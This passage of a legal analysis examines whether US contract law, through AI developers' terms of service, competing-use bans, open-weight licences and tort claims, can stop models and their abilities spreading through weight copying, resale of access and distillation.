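# Whether contract law can restrain the spread of AI models and their capabilities

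## How AI models spread and what a contract is

AI developers rely heavily on contracts to control who may use their models and for what. A person who opens a chatbot account agrees to terms of service, the standard contract that the developer sets for every user. A person who downloads a model usually does so under a licence, and a large business customer may negotiate its own agreement. Many of these documents forbid the customer to use the model, or the text it produces, to build a competing model. In *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, Newman and Sawicki (2026) examined 86 generative AI tools and found that all of them had online terms. They note that US courts treat such terms as contracts.

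It is less clear whether the contracts achieve much. A model that cost a great deal to train can reach people the developer never dealt with, and so can its abilities. How far contract law can prevent that depends on whom a restriction binds, whether a court will enforce it and what the developer can collect by winning. It also depends on what export rules and technical barriers can do that a contract cannot. This report draws mostly on US law because most of the developers and nearly all the cases are American.

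### Weights, outputs and distillation

A language model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training starts with random numbers and adjusts them until the model gets better at predicting a huge collection of text. The finished weights determine how the model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as an answer. Running them requires a program, but Henderson and Lemley (2025) point out in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that this program is usually easy to rewrite. For practical purposes, then, anyone who has the weights has the model. Peter Henderson is a computer scientist at Princeton and Mark Lemley is a law professor at Stanford, and in their article they test the main developers' terms against US law.

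Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Meta's Llama models are a well-known example. Other developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers use the model through a chatbot page or an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive replies. API customers get text back and never see the weights.

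A competitor can still use that text for distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Suppose the teacher is asked "Why does ice float?" and answers "Ice is less dense than water." Given the same question and the opening words "Ice is less", an untrained student might assign a probability of 2 per cent to "dense" as the next word. A training step adjusts the student's weights slightly to raise that probability, perhaps to 3 per cent, and does the same for every other word of the reply. One question and answer has almost no effect, but after many thousands of them the student tends to answer as the teacher would, even on questions that were not in the set.

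In symbols, if the questions are $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and the teacher's replies are $y_1, \dots, y_N$, training looks for student weights $\theta$ that make

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log q_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

as large as possible, where $q_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the student would have given the teacher's reply. *SODA* (2026), a technical paper on distillation, describes this as the dominant approach where the teacher's owner lets out nothing but text. More elaborate methods exist. In one, a further model learns to tell the teacher's replies from the student's, and the student trains to score better with it.

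A developer that distils its own model has an advantage, because it can see the probability the teacher gave to every possible next word. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes this "white-box" distillation from the "black-box" kind, which uses only the teacher's text and is what an outsider with an API account can do. The text can be enough. Henderson and Lemley (2024, preprint) give the example of Alpaca, which Stanford researchers made by training Llama, an open-weight model, further on answers from an OpenAI model. Alpaca's output resembled that of OpenAI's ChatGPT, although Alpaca was a much smaller model.

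Distillation is not improper in itself. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, acknowledges in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that leading developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions for customers. It objects to competitors who distil other developers' models without permission, and so acquire abilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost of developing them independently.

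### Three routes of spread

People can gain access to a model or its abilities by copying the weights, using the model as a service, or training another model on its outputs. The developer's position is very different in each case.

Anyone who copies a model's weights has an exact copy of the model and can run it on their own machines, so the developer cannot monitor its use or switch it off. The holder can also alter the copy. Henderson and Lemley cite research in which removing three per cent of a model's weights also removed its safety guardrails. Weights may spread through a lawful download, a leak or a theft, and they are hard to recover afterwards. When unofficial sites began hosting Llama, Meta sent them takedown requests under copyright law. According to Henderson and Lemley, Meta eventually gave up as the copies multiplied and recipients contested the requests.

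Offering a model as a service spreads it far less, because customers don't receive the weights. The developer can monitor traffic and close accounts, though Henderson and Lemley note that monitoring involves looking at material customers may consider confidential. People can still get access without the developer's permission. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, but it describes proxy businesses that resell access there through networks of false accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts running at once.

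Training on outputs falls somewhere between the two. The student is not a copy of the teacher and typically gains only some of its abilities, but the student's maker controls the resulting weights, so closing the maker's account does not remove those abilities. Anthropic, which in February 2026 accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude on a large scale, argues that a student is also unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards. Anthropic has an interest in making this claim, but it fits how the training works. A student learns from the replies its maker collected, and a maker who wants coding skill has little reason to collect refusals to help with weapons.

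People combine these routes. The Alpaca researchers needed both Llama's weights and another company's outputs. A competitor might buy access to a service, use its answers to train a student model, and publish the student's weights, which anyone can then copy. Someone can also train a student without an account on the service, because users post model outputs online and researchers publish large collections of them.

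### How a contract comes about

A contract needs an offer from one side and an acceptance from the other. With an AI service, the developer's terms are the offer, and the customer typically accepts by clicking a button or signing. In California, where several of the largest developers have their headquarters, the standard jury instruction on forming a contract is the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 302. Contract Formation* (2025). It requires the plaintiff to prove that the terms were clear enough for both sides to understand their duties, that each side agreed to give the other something of value, and that both agreed to the terms.

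Under the same instruction, a promise *not* to do something can count as a thing of value. This suits developers, who often want a customer to promise not to build a rival, as well as to pay. The instruction also requires jurors to judge agreement by what a reasonable person would conclude from each side's words and conduct, and to disregard hidden intentions. A customer who clicks "I agree" without reading may therefore still have agreed.

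A customer who wants different terms needs the developer to accept them. Under a companion instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 309. Contract Formation* (2025), a reply that adds a new term is not an acceptance. The rules are much the same elsewhere in the country. The Massachusetts model instruction, *Contracts* (2024), requires an offer, an acceptance and "consideration", the legal word for the exchange of value, and it allows people to show agreement through conduct as well as in writing.

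A party breaches a contract by failing to do what it requires or doing what it forbids. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 303. Breach of Contract* (2025), a plaintiff seeking damages must also prove that the contract existed, that the plaintiff did what the contract required of it in all significant respects or had an excuse for not doing so, and that the breach is connected to some harm. A developer may find it hard to put a figure on the harm from one customer's misuse of some of a model's answers.

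### Contracts, property rights and licences

*ProCD, Incorporated, v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals decision from the Seventh Circuit that lawyers still argue over, shows what a contract can and cannot do. ProCD had spent more than $10 million compiling a database from over 3,000 telephone directories. It sold the database on discs to the general public for about $150 and charged businesses more. The cheaper version's licence limited it to non-commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought a copy, ignored the licence, and sold the listings over the internet for less than ProCD's commercial price.

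The court assumed that ProCD had no copyright in the listings but still held Zeidenberg to the licence. The software had displayed the terms on his screen, and he could not continue until he indicated acceptance. He could have returned the package for a refund if he disliked the terms. He accepted ProCD's offer by going ahead.

The judges distinguished this from ownership. "A copyright is a right against the world," they wrote, whereas a contract generally affects only its parties. Somebody who found one of ProCD's discs in the street would not be bound by the licence, although ProCD's copyright in the search program on the disc would still restrict copying of that program.

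A contract binds only those who agreed to it, a rule lawyers call privity. If a customer promises not to train a rival model on a chatbot's answers and then does so, the developer has a claim for breach. But if the customer posts the answers online and a stranger trains on them, the stranger has broken no promise. To stop the stranger, the developer would need a right that holds against everyone. Henderson and Lemley doubt that developers have one, because they think copyright probably covers neither the outputs nor the weights.

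A licence is permission to do what a legal right would otherwise forbid. The owner of the copyright in a program can stop other people copying it, and a licence allows them to copy it on certain conditions. Anyone who copies it outside those conditions infringes copyright, whether or not they ever promised anything. A promise not to do something, by contrast, restricts an act that would otherwise be lawful. If nothing is given in return, the promise is usually unenforceable. If something is, the promise is a contract, which generally binds only the people who agreed to it.

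A single document can contain both kinds of restriction. Henderson and Lemley explain that US law separates a licence's "conditions", which limit the permission itself and support a copyright suit, from its "covenants", which are only promises and support a suit for breach of contract. This difference decided *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). According to Creative Commons' *Jacobsen v Katzer*, a company had put a programmer's code into its commercial product without following the open-source licence. The trial court refused to treat this as copyright infringement, but the Federal Circuit, another appeals court, set that decision aside because it read the licence's restrictions as conditions.

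Some free-software advocates maintain that an open-source licence is not a contract at all. TechnoLlama's *A licence or a contract*, a post on a law blog, rejects this distinction as artificial. Either way, a condition in a copyright licence works only if copyright protects the licensed material. If it doesn't, the user needs no permission, and the developer can rely only on whatever promise the user made.

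Export controls and technical access controls can also restrict AI, and neither depends on anyone's promise. An export control is a rule of public law that requires government permission to send goods, software or technology to certain countries or persons, as the United States requires for some advanced AI chips. The government enforces it, even against people who never agreed to it. A technical access control is a measure in the system, such as an identity check or a usage limit, that restricts who can use a model and how. It works without a court, but mainly while the developer runs the system, so it does little to restrict the use of weights that someone else has already copied.

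### Restricting what one does not own

Henderson and Lemley begin their article by asking whether a company that gives you something it does not own can stop you from using it in ways the company dislikes. People who think in terms of land and goods tend to say yes, because the company did not have to hand the thing over. Henderson and Lemley suspect that these people are quietly assuming the company owned it. People who think in terms of information are more likely to say no. It would be bizarre, they suggest, for a dictionary's publisher to control what readers do with a word they learned there.

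AI outputs raise this problem because several developers disclaim ownership of what their models write, or assign it to the user, and still forbid the user to use it to compete with them. Henderson and Lemley call the law on such restrictions "complicated". It varies with the kind of use the company wants to prevent and the person it wants to stop, and federal appeals courts disagree about when a contract can forbid copying that copyright law allows. Henderson and Lemley are sceptical of the restrictions, which they think "may be built on a house of cards". *ProCD* is the obvious case on the other side, because the company won without any assumed copyright in the listings, though the man it sued had accepted its terms on his own screen.

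## What the terms and licences forbid

OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid customers to use their services, or their models' output, to compete with them. They word the ban differently, so conduct that breaches one company's terms can comply with the other's. Each company has one set of terms for individuals and another for businesses and software developers. Licences for open-weight models also contain restrictions, but these depend more on copyright.

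### Competing-use bans

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individual ChatGPT users, forbid them to "use Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI". OpenAI's European terms contain the same ban, according to *No Use of Output to Compete with OpenAI*, an entry by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms.

The ban covers using outputs to build a rival model, not other kinds of rival product. It doesn't matter why the user asked the questions. Someone who saves two years of ChatGPT answers for reference and then decides to train a rival chatbot on them breaks the promise at that point. But the ban apparently doesn't stop a user from planning a writing app with ChatGPT, even one that competes with OpenAI for customers, if the app runs on another company's existing model.

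OpenAI's business agreement has a similar ban with two exceptions. The May 2025 version lets customers use outputs to train models that mainly sort or classify data, provided they don't distribute or sell those models. It also lets them use outputs to fine-tune (train further) the models that OpenAI offers for fine-tuning. A shop could therefore use OpenAI's outputs to train a small model that sorts complaints by topic. If it sold that model to other shops, it would lose the exception and have to argue that a complaint sorter doesn't compete with OpenAI.

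OpenAI's updated business agreement took effect on 1 January 2026. *Shadow Derivatives* (McCabe, 2026), an essay by a lawyer who spent twenty years negotiating technology contracts, cites it as an example of terms that prohibit training competing systems on outputs.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* restrict more products. A customer may not "access the Services to build a competing product or service", and training a competing model is only one example. The maker of the writing app above could breach this term by using Claude to build the app, if the app competed with something Anthropic sells.

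In another respect Anthropic's wording is narrower than OpenAI's, because whether it applies depends on why the customer used the service. A business that collected Claude's answers while running a help desk, and only later decided to train a rival model on them, could argue that it had not accessed Claude in order to build a competitor. It could not make that argument under OpenAI's wording.

Neither company defines "compete". This is awkward for Anthropic's business customers, because the same terms allow them to use Claude "to power products and services" for their own customers. Anthropic sells a chat assistant to the public, so a company that builds one on Claude is arguably breaching the same terms that allow it to build products. Anthropic can expressly approve exceptions, and a cautious customer would ask for one.

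Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) forbid individuals to develop competing products, "including to develop or train any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models". Read alone, the quoted words would stop a student from using Claude to train a model that recognises birdsong. The more natural reading is that they illustrate the ban on competing products, so a model that doesn't compete falls outside it. US courts often resolve an ambiguity in a standard contract against the company that drafted it. Anthropic tries to avoid this in its business terms, though not in the consumer passage, by having both sides agree that neither counts as the drafter.

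| Terms | Restricted conduct | Kind of rival | Stated exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, individuals | Using outputs | Models | None |
| OpenAI, businesses (May 2025) | Using outputs, or permitting end users to do so | AI models | In-house classifiers; fine-tuning OpenAI's own models |
| Anthropic, individuals | Accessing or using the service, or helping someone else to | Any product or service | None |
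| Anthropic, businesses | Accessing the service, or supporting a third party's attempt | Any product or service | Anthropic's express approval |

Buying through an intermediary does not seem to avoid these bans. In 2024 Anthropic applied its ban to customers who used Claude through Vertex, Google's cloud platform for AI. Carahsoft, which resells technology to US government agencies, publishes versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business terms that also contain the bans.

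Both companies also restrict how people collect outputs, whatever the purpose. Individual ChatGPT users may not extract outputs "automatically or programmatically", so a script that gathers 50,000 answers breaches the terms even if its author only wants to study them. Anthropic forbids individuals to use bots or scripts unless they connect through an API key or have permission. Business customers need automated access, so OpenAI allows them to extract data in the ways the service permits, but it forbids them to reverse engineer the service, which it defines to include "model extraction or stealing attacks". A developer can enforce these clauses without proving that anybody built a competitor.

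### Access terms

Access terms govern who may have an account and how they may use it. OpenAI and Anthropic require individuals to give accurate account details and forbid them to share their logins. OpenAI's business customers may not resell or lease access to their accounts, or buy, sell or transfer API keys. They also may not bypass rate limits, which cap how many requests an account can make in a given time, or configure the service to avoid the usage limits in their order. Anthropic lets business customers resell its services only with its express approval.

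The proxy businesses that Anthropic says resell Claude in China would be breaking several of these terms. A developer can prove a breach by showing that a customer gave false details or resold access, even if it never learns how the model's answers were used.

Some geographic limits repeat public law. OpenAI's customers must comply with US sanctions and export rules, and may not use the service for the benefit of an embargoed country or a person on a government restricted list. Other limits are the company's own choice. OpenAI publishes a list of supported countries, and business customers may not use the service, or offer it to others, anywhere else. Anthropic's contract incorporates a similar policy on supported regions by reference. A country can therefore be off limits under the contract even where no export rule forbids the sale.

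A company with a foreign subsidiary can easily avoid limits based on location. In September 2025 Anthropic responded by excluding companies controlled by owners from unsupported regions such as China, wherever they operate. The exclusion covers any company more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a region. A Singapore company owned by a Chinese one is thus ineligible, even if all its staff and computers are in Singapore.

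A rule about ownership is harder to apply than a rule about location. An internet address helps show where a customer is, but not who its shareholders are, and they can own it indirectly through several companies. Anthropic's business customers must cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including to verify their identity and how they use the service. This gives Anthropic contractual grounds to ask about ownership and to suspend a customer that won't answer, but much less protection against one that answers falsely.

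### Owning an output without being free to use it

OpenAI tells individual users that they "own the Output" and assigns them whatever rights it has in that output, but forbids them to use it to develop a competing model. Many people find this contradictory. In the blog post *Demystifying OpenAI's Terms of Use with Regards to Dataset Licenses*, Hartford argues that because users own the outputs, they can release them under a permissive open-source licence, and that others can then train on them without being bound by OpenAI's restrictions.

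The contradiction is less serious than it looks, because a ChatGPT user can own an answer and still be bound by a promise to OpenAI not to use it in certain ways. Similarly, a homeowner who agrees with a neighbour not to build above two storeys still owns the house. Hartford is right about strangers, but the user remains bound, even if they call the text open source. Anthropic's customers face a further risk if they publish outputs for others to train on, because they have also agreed not to support a third party's attempt to build a competitor.

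Anthropic assigns customers its interest in Claude's outputs "subject to" their compliance with the terms. A customer who trains a rival model on those outputs might therefore never have received Anthropic's rights in them, and Anthropic could try to assert those rights against other people who hold the text. But the assignment covers only Anthropic's interest "if any", and if nobody has copyright in the outputs, Anthropic has no rights to withhold. A separate sentence in the business terms also weakens this theory, because Anthropic agrees there that the customer owns its outputs and does not mention compliance.

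Providers commonly assign outputs to users. Of the 86 tools Newman and Sawicki examined, 57 had terms that left any copyright in the outputs with the user, and another four made the user's rights depend on whether the user paid. For 54 of the 86, the provider took a non-exclusive licence, which lets it use the outputs without stopping the user from doing so.

### Business agreements and negotiation

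The documents leave room for customers to negotiate these restrictions. For example, a customer's order form prevails if it conflicts with OpenAI's standard business agreement. But McCabe reports that large businesses negotiate prices, service levels and indemnities (promises to cover the other side's losses from certain claims), and rarely change the ownership and use restrictions. The evidence is mainly McCabe's own experience, not a survey of contracts, but the government versions of the OpenAI and Anthropic terms fit the description.

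Business agreements contain terms that individuals don't get, and several of them protect the customer. Both companies promise to keep a business customer's confidential information secret, and both count the customer's outputs as part of that information. As drafted, these clauses restrain the developer, so they don't stop customers from publishing large collections of outputs, which could spread the model's abilities. Customers must still comply with the competing-use ban and the developer's other policies.

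The standard agreements give developers little power to inspect what customers do with outputs. An audit clause could let a developer examine a customer's records to check whether outputs had gone into a training set. The audits in OpenAI's agreement cover OpenAI's own security, and customers may ask for the reports once a year. Anthropic's right to request information comes closer, but the agreement ties it to compliance with Anthropic's usage policy and doesn't mention access to training data. A developer that wanted to inspect a customer's training process would need to negotiate for that right.

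Flow-down clauses deal with customers who have customers of their own. Suppose a software company builds a tutoring app on OpenAI's API. The pupils who use the app receive the model's answers but may never have dealt with OpenAI. OpenAI's agreement forbids the company to "permit End Users" to use outputs for competing models, and it defines end users to include anyone who uses the company's app. The company is responsible for what they do. If one of them breaks the rules, OpenAI can ask the company to suspend that person's account, and can suspend it directly if the company doesn't act promptly.

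A strict flow-down clause would go further and require the customer to write the same ban into its own terms. OpenAI's clause doesn't specify how the customer must restrain its users, although copying the ban is the obvious method. Anthropic requires both customers and their users to comply with its terms, but it addresses the competing-use ban to the customer. If a user's breach of the ban leads a third party to sue Anthropic, the customer must defend Anthropic and pay any judgment. Both developers rely on their customers to police people further down the chain.

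### Disputes, changes and damages

Besides the restrictions in these contracts, Newman and Sawicki recorded how providers handle disputes. They built their sample from a venture capital firm's list of popular tools and a law firm's list of tools its clients wanted to follow. They collected the terms between January and May 2025, and at least two research assistants reviewed each set.

Of the 86 sets of terms studied, 47 had arbitration clauses, which send disputes to a private decision-maker instead of a court. That is about 55 per cent, although a footnote in the paper gives 51. An earlier study of online terms across other industries found such clauses in 66 per cent.

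More unusually, 28 of the 47 clauses let the parties take intellectual property disputes to court, and eight did so for suits seeking only an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something. A developer suing over a competing-use ban cannot assume that the first of these exceptions applies, because a broken promise about outputs is a contract claim and may involve no intellectual property. OpenAI avoids most of this difficulty by allowing either side to go to court for an order to stop "unauthorized use or abuse of the Services". Anthropic's business terms also let both sides seek such orders. A claim for money would generally go to arbitration under either company's terms.

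Providers also keep the power to change the contract. Newman and Sawicki found that 76 of the 86 sets of terms let the provider but not the user make changes, and 47 allowed changes without meaningful notice. OpenAI does promise individuals 30 days' notice of changes that materially harm them, and Anthropic's changes to its business terms generally take effect 30 days after it posts them or gives notice. But either company can still widen a ban for existing customers who keep using the service. Most US courts enforce such powers, according to Newman and Sawicki, but some have refused. In 2025 a federal appeals court held that one company's power to change its terms made its arbitration agreement non-binding.

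Limits on damages were nearly as common. Seventy-two sets of terms fixed or capped the amount a claimant could recover, often at the greater of a small fixed sum and what the user had paid. Newman and Sawicki criticise these limits for leaving injured users with little compensation.

Anthropic's business terms also limit what Anthropic can recover from a customer. They cap each side's liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months and exclude lost profits, with no exception for breach of the competing-use ban. If a customer paid $200,000 for a year of answers and trained a successful rival on them, Anthropic could recover at most $200,000 in damages if a court applied the cap as written. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement protects OpenAI better. It lets OpenAI claim lost profits when a customer breaches the use restrictions, and its 12-month cap does not apply to wilful misconduct,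 which would presumably include a deliberate distillation campaign.

### Contracts as a substitute for ownership

McCabe thinks these clauses have a greater effect together than they do separately. An AI company's lasting value, in McCabe's view, lies more in what its models have learned, which is stored in their weights, than in any particular answer. US copyright law protects expression and deliberately excludes systems and methods. McCabe concludes that it doesn't cover weights, because they make a model function and express nothing to a reader. Patents suit discrete inventions better than gradual learning. Trade secret law can protect some functional information, but only while it stays secret, and it allows rivals to discover the same information independently.

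Contracts fill the gap in several steps. The developer sells a service, so the customer never acquires the model. The developer also defines the customer's output narrowly, as the text or image returned, and reserves every right it hasn't expressly granted. Many agreements give the developer any improvements to the service, including those from a customer's corrections. The competing-use ban stops customers from using the answers to recover what the model has learned. McCabe calls the result "contractual derivatives", meaning assets that work much like intellectual property although no statute creates them.

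McCabe's main example is a bank that licenses a system for detecting fraud. The bank's transaction records and corrections make the system better, and the contract gives all those improvements to the vendor, which then sells the better system to the bank's competitors. McCabe wants courts to ask three questions before they enforce such a contract:

- Does it give one side exclusive control over learning that intellectual property law leaves unprotected?
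- Could the customer see and value what it was giving up when it agreed?
- Would enforcement undermine copyright's decision to leave systems and methods free?

McCabe does not want courts to strike these contracts down wholesale. A court might read a vague restriction narrowly, or insist on clearer disclosure.

McCabe argues that even a sophisticated customer can't observe changes in a model's weights or measure its own contribution to them. This answers the view that businesses can look after themselves and that courts should hold them to what they signed. The argument is persuasive for the bank, but less so for the competing-use bans in the OpenAI and Anthropic terms, which are short and fairly plain. A company that plans to train its own model can see what it is giving up, even if it can't be sure how far "competing" extends.

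The terms also complicate McCabe's account, in which learning flows only from customers to developers. Anthropic promises not to train on its business customers' inputs and outputs, and OpenAI promises the same unless the customer explicitly agrees. Both companies may train on an individual's conversations unless that person opts out, and Anthropic makes some exceptions even then. A developer may therefore learn little from its business customers, and for them McCabe's argument is strongest when it concerns the contract's limits on what they can use to train another model.

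## Who is bound by the terms

A developer that sues over any of these restrictions must first show that the defendant agreed to it. This is usually easy if the defendant opened an account, but it gets harder as a model's answers or weights pass to people who never dealt with the developer.

### Agreeing with a click

US courts ask whether a person had notice of the terms and then did something that showed acceptance. In *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, described two extremes of online agreement. With "clickwrap", a website displays the terms and the user must tick a box marked "I agree" to continue. Courts routinely enforce these agreements. With "browsewrap", the site only links to its terms, and its operator treats continued use as acceptance. Courts are more reluctant to enforce these agreements because many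 visitors never learn that the terms exist.

Many sign-up pages fall in between. They use what lawyers call a "sign-in wrap", a link to the terms near a button that has another purpose, such as creating an account. Unless the operator can prove that the user actually knew of the agreement, the Ninth Circuit requires reasonably conspicuous notice and an action, such as a click, that unambiguously shows assent. In *Berman* the notice was in tiny grey type above a large green "continue" button. The court held that two women who had supposedly pressed the button had not agreed to the terms.

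Small design details can decide these cases. In *Schlueter-Beckner v. SimpliSafe, Inc* (2026), an unpublished ruling that does not set a precedent, the Ninth Circuit held that customers had not agreed to the terms when they bought alarm equipment on a page where the notice was smaller and fainter than the "Place order" button. Two other forms also failed to bind customers, partly because the notice referred to "submitting this number" while the button said "Next". But both sides accepted that another of the company's forms had created a contract.

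Court rulings on online agreements are hard to predict. The Ninth Circuit rejected two sign-in agreements within two months in 2025, according to *Ninth Circuit Reinforces Stricter Standards for Online User Agreements*, a note by the law firm Fenwick. One belonged to ClassPass, a fitness company. A dissenting judge in that case warned that "minor differences between websites will yield opposite results". A court later held a different customer to ClassPass's terms, according to *Remember When the Ninth Circuit Rejected Classpass’ TOS Formation?*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog.

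The company must also prove what the user saw. Another post on Eric Goldman's blog, *If You Don't Keep Good Records, Don't Be Surprised*, describes a case in which a screenshot showed two tick boxes, but the company could not show that users had to tick the first. The court found no clear assent. The National Law Review's *From Click to Contract* (2026) advises keeping a record of every version of the sign-up page, and of when and how each user accepted.

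Most of these disputes involve consumers who want to avoid arbitration. A developer suing a rival laboratory should find it easier to show that a contract was formed, because the rival probably knew about the terms and may well impose similar ones itself. Henderson and Lemley think many AI companies already clear what they call a "low barrier". When they wrote, people had to accept terms to open a Claude account, and ChatGPT's home page had a blue link to its terms. But OpenAI also let people use a version of ChatGPT without logging in. To hold those visitors to a contract, OpenAI would have to rely on the link and their use of the site, which is closer to browsewrap.

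### Collecting data without logging in

In *Meta Platforms, Inc. v. Bright Data Ltd* (2024), the Northern District of California found that Bright Data had not breached Meta's terms, even though it knew about them. Bright Data, an Israeli company, sells data that it scrapes (collects with automated tools) from websites. One of its products was a set of 615 million Instagram records, priced at $860,000. In November 2022 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, told Bright Data to stop. Bright Data closed its Facebook and Instagram accounts within days, which it said it had used only for advertising, and told Meta that it rejected the terms. It continued to scrape pages that anyone could see without an account.

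Judge Edward Chen ruled for Bright Data on the contract claims because Meta lacked adequate evidence that Bright Data had scraped while logged in. Bright Data had bypassed CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated programs, but Chen did not consider that equivalent to bypassing a password.

The case then depended on whether the terms covered scraping by someone who was logged out. Facebook's terms governed "your use" of the site, and Chen read this to mean what account holders do while logged in. Visitors without accounts did not see the terms, and nobody asked them to agree. In its 2009 terms, Facebook had claimed to bind anyone who accessed the site, registered or not, but Meta had since removed those words. Chen thought Meta's reading was also reasonable, but he preferred Bright Data's, partly because courts resolve doubts about a standard contract against the company that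 wrote it.

On this reading, Bright Data had not breached the terms even while it had accounts, because its scraping did not involve those accounts. For the period after it closed the accounts, Meta relied on a clause that kept some of Facebook's terms "in place". Chen refused to treat this clause as a lifetime ban on scraping. Otherwise, someone who opened an account and deleted it a minute later could never again scrape pages that anyone who had never had an account was free to scrape. Meta could still sue over the later sale of data that a user had wrongfully collected before closing an account.

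No appeals court reviewed the decision. Meta dropped its remaining claim a month later and gave up its right to appeal, according to Law360's *Meta Platforms, Inc. v. Bright Data Ltd*. Before the decision, scrapers who continued despite knowing that a site's terms forbade scraping had usually lost, whether or not they were logged in, as McCarthy explains in *Game On! Bright Data Scores Major Victory in Web-Scraping Dispute with Meta* (2024). McCarthy asks whether Meta could change its terms and send another demand. Much of Chen's reasoning depended on Meta's wording, so better drafting might help. But Chen also wrote that the terms could not apply to a mere visitor "as a matter of basic contract law", and redrafting would not change that.

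AI developers are less exposed than Meta because most access to their models requires an account. The ruling could still help a company that has an account but gets its training data elsewhere. Suppose a rival's staff use ChatGPT to draft emails, and its engineers download a public collection of ChatGPT answers. The rival could argue, as Bright Data did, that the download did not involve its accounts. OpenAI would reply that its terms ban any use of "Output" to build a competing model. A court would then have to decide whether the ban covers answers ChatGPT gave to other people.

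The argument is much weaker for a rival that collected the answers through its own account and then closed the account, because training on those answers would stem directly from what it did as a customer.

### Accounts under false names

If a laboratory in a country that a developer doesn't serve opens an account under an invented name, the person who saw the notice and clicked the button has probably still made a contract, because courts judge agreement by conduct. If the contract requires accurate account details, as the OpenAI and Anthropic terms for individuals do, that person has also broken it immediately.

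Customers who lie about who they are are probably still bound by the terms. Under general contract law, a party tricked into a contract can usually either cancel it or enforce it, and a developer that wanted to rely on its ban on competing uses would enforce it.

An employee or contractor may have opened the account on the laboratory's behalf. A company that authorises someone to make a contract for it is generally a party to that contract, even if the person kept the company's name secret. Proving that the account was opened for the laboratory is harder, because the developer may have only an email address, a payment card and the internet address of a proxy business.

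Variant, an investment firm, sees distillation as a useful check on the largest developers. Its analysis, *License to Distill*, still rates claims over fake accounts and evaded bans among the strongest that Anthropic could bring, partly because the same conduct may support a claim for computer misuse.

### From a reseller to a rival

A model's answers can also reach a rival developer without anyone lying. For example, a developer might sell API access to a reseller that uses it to run a homework app. A pupil could save 10,000 of the app's answers and post them online as a public dataset. A rival could then download the dataset and train a model on it.

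The reseller's contract with the developer forbids it to train a competing model and, if the contract resembles OpenAI's, to permit its users to train one. The developer can sue if the reseller breaks those promises, but the reseller may not have done so here, since it trained nothing and may not have known about the dataset. A clause that makes the reseller responsible for its users helps the developer only if the pupil did something the contract forbids.

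The pupil accepted the reseller's terms, so any promise was to the reseller. Only the reseller could sue over it, with two exceptions. The developer could sue too if the app had made the pupil accept the developer's own terms. The developer might also have a claim if the reseller's terms gave it one, because US law lets outsiders enforce contracts that the parties intended to benefit them.

Even if a developer could sue a pupil who posted its model's answers, the pupil might not have breached the terms. Henderson and Lemley point out that AI companies generally don't stop users from sharing outputs, and posting answers is different from training a model on them. Anthropic's ban on helping others to build a competitor might apply to someone who posted the answers for a rival's benefit, but probably not to someone who wanted to help classmates.

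Neither the website that hosts the dataset nor the rival has made any promise to the developer about these answers, assuming the rival has no account of its own. The developer therefore has no contract claim against the rival, the one company that did what the developer wanted to prevent. Henderson and Lemley add that a claim against whoever first shared the outputs may be "cold comfort" if that is an individual or a small business, since the rival can carry on.

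### Weights without their licence

People can pass on model weights in the same way. Anyone who downloads Llama or the image model Stable Diffusion from an official source has to click to accept a licence. Henderson and Lemley found that others regularly repost models with the licence altered or missing. One outside website let people use Stable Diffusion without any terms on the page.

Someone who downloads the weights from the official source has agreed to the licence. Open-weight licences generally allow sharing, so reposting the weights may be allowed. But if the licence requires every copy to include its text, reposting the weights without that text is a breach. The developer can sue the reposter if it can identify them, but the account may be anonymous. A second person who downloads the weights from that repost, without the licence text, has not agreed to the licence.

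The developer could write to the second person and enclose the licence, but a letter probably wouldn't create a contract. In *Register.com v. Verio*, the older case that McCarthy mentions, Verio kept taking data from Register.com's database after it knew that Register.com offered the data only on certain terms. But somebody who already has a model's weights needs nothing more from the developer, and can ignore the letter and keep running the model.

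### Ways to reach a stranger

A developer might argue that the rival acted through the pupil. If the rival had hired the pupil to collect answers and told the pupil what to ask, the pupil might have been the rival's agent. The rival would then be a party to any contract the pupil made on its behalf. In this example that contract is with the reseller, so the developer would still need a right to enforce it. Buying a finished dataset does not alone make the seller the buyer's agent.

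Variant thinks it would be very difficult for Anthropic to bring a contract claim against a company that bought outputs from a reseller, unless Anthropic could show that the two had "acted in concert". Similarly, Henderson and Lemley suggest that the first user might be liable for working with an outsider to breach the contract. But working with a party to a contract does not in itself make someone a party to it. Evidence of a shared plan is probably most useful for proving agency, or for proving that the company induced a breach.

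An outsider who induces a breach of contract can be liable for tortious interference, a civil wrong, even if the outsider never promised anything. In California, the developer would have to prove that it had a valid contract with the customer, that the rival knew of the contract and meant to cause a breach, and that the rival's conduct caused a breach and resulting harm.

It should be easy to prove that another AI company knew about the large developers' standard terms, because the developers publish them. It is harder to prove that the company caused a breach. The pupil posted the answers before the rival was involved, so the rival did not induce any breach. The developer would have a better case if the rival had bought conversations from Claude users through a browser plug-in, a method Variant describes.

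The tort of inducing breach of contract also requires a breach. Selling conversations to a company that the user knows is building a rival would probably breach Anthropic's ban on helping competitors, but it might not breach terms that leave users free to share outputs. Henderson and Lemley think that even a user who ran queries for another company's reverse-engineering project would probably comply with the terms. The tort also depends on the underlying promise, so it is of little use if a court refuses to enforce the competing-use ban.

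Meta included an interference claim in its suit against Bright Data, but the Northern District of California ruled only on the contract claims before Meta abandoned the case. Reddit has made a similar claim against Anthropic over the scraping of its website.

### Restrictions that travel with a thing

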